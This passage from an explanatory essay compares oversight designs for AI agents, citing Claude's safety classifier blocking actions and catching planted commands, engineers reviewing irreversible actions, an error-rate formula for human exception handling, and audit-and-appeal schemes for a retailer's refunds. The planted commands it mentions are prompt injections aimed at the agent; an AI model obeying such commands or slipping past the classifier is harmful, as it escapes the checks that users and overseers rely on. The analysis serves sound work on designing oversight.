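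Across all users, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At the payroll company Gusto, the classifier blocked something in about 10% of recent sessions. These results come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and from customers it chose to interview. They measure speed, and none compares the amount of damage before and after the change. A 10% blocking rate is as ambiguous as a 97% approval rate. Anthropic's experiment, in which the classifier stopped far more planted commands than the testers did, is better evidence for this design.

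These engineers still personally check actions that affect other people or are hard to reverse, and that they are well placed to judge. The engineer at Nuro checks each code review that Claude writes on his behalf before it reaches a colleague. A manager at the health technology company Garner Health doesn't let the agent send messages or emails without approval. An engineer at Gusto verifies every step when he works on live systems.

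The weak point of this design is that the people and the software each have to do their part well. *READY or Not* (2026) sets this out in a formula. If the agent passes on a share *e* of cases, gets a share *s* of the remaining ones right, and people get a share *h* of the exceptions right, then

share of all cases settled correctly = (1 − *e*) × *s* + *e* × *h*

In the refund office, *e* is 5% and *s* is 99%. If reviewers get 90% of the exceptions right, they make 50 errors a day and the office makes 145 in total. If they are overloaded and get only 60% right, they make 200 and the total rises to 295. The agent hasn't changed, but the office now makes about twice as many errors, most of them in cases a person decided.

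Handling exceptions also doesn't catch silent errors, so staff need to review some unflagged cases as well. Chohlas-Wood's simulation of SNAP payments supports this. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target error rate, and adding ordinary review of other cases raised that to 25. When the AI flagged all of those errors, adding ordinary review still raised the number from 21 to 27.

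With that addition, this is probably the best design for most of the retailer's refunds. It is defensible where errors usually leave some sign, most decisions are moderately important, and the people responsible for exceptions have enough time to handle them. It is a poor choice for a team that already has a backlog.

### When people audit and put things right

The retailer could also stop reviewing individual cases before a decision. The agent would settle every case, paying small claims when in doubt, while staff audited samples and handled appeals. A full daily audit takes three reviewers. Every 128 appeals a day would require one more reviewer at three minutes per appeal, and more if appeals take longer.

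This works for choosing couriers and for doubtful £10 claims, where mistakes cost little and the retailer pays for them. Britain now allows it for many decisions that matter much more, provided people can contest the result and reach a human. As with the lender's 20-second files, it also frees staff from nominal approvals, so they can spend proper time on the people who object.

This design depends heavily on people objecting. Suppose 40 of the 95 daily errors are wrongful refusals, and 5% of those customers appeal, the share Cigna expected. Appeals would reveal two wrongful refusals a day. The customers least likely to appeal may also be those least able to bear the loss, so the design is hard to defend for benefits, medicines or frozen bank accounts, even if the agent is very accurate.

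The retailer can use its records to make up for some of this. If an audit finds that the agent has been misreading one courier's reports, staff can look up every refusal that relied on those reports and pay the affected customers without waiting for them to get in touch.
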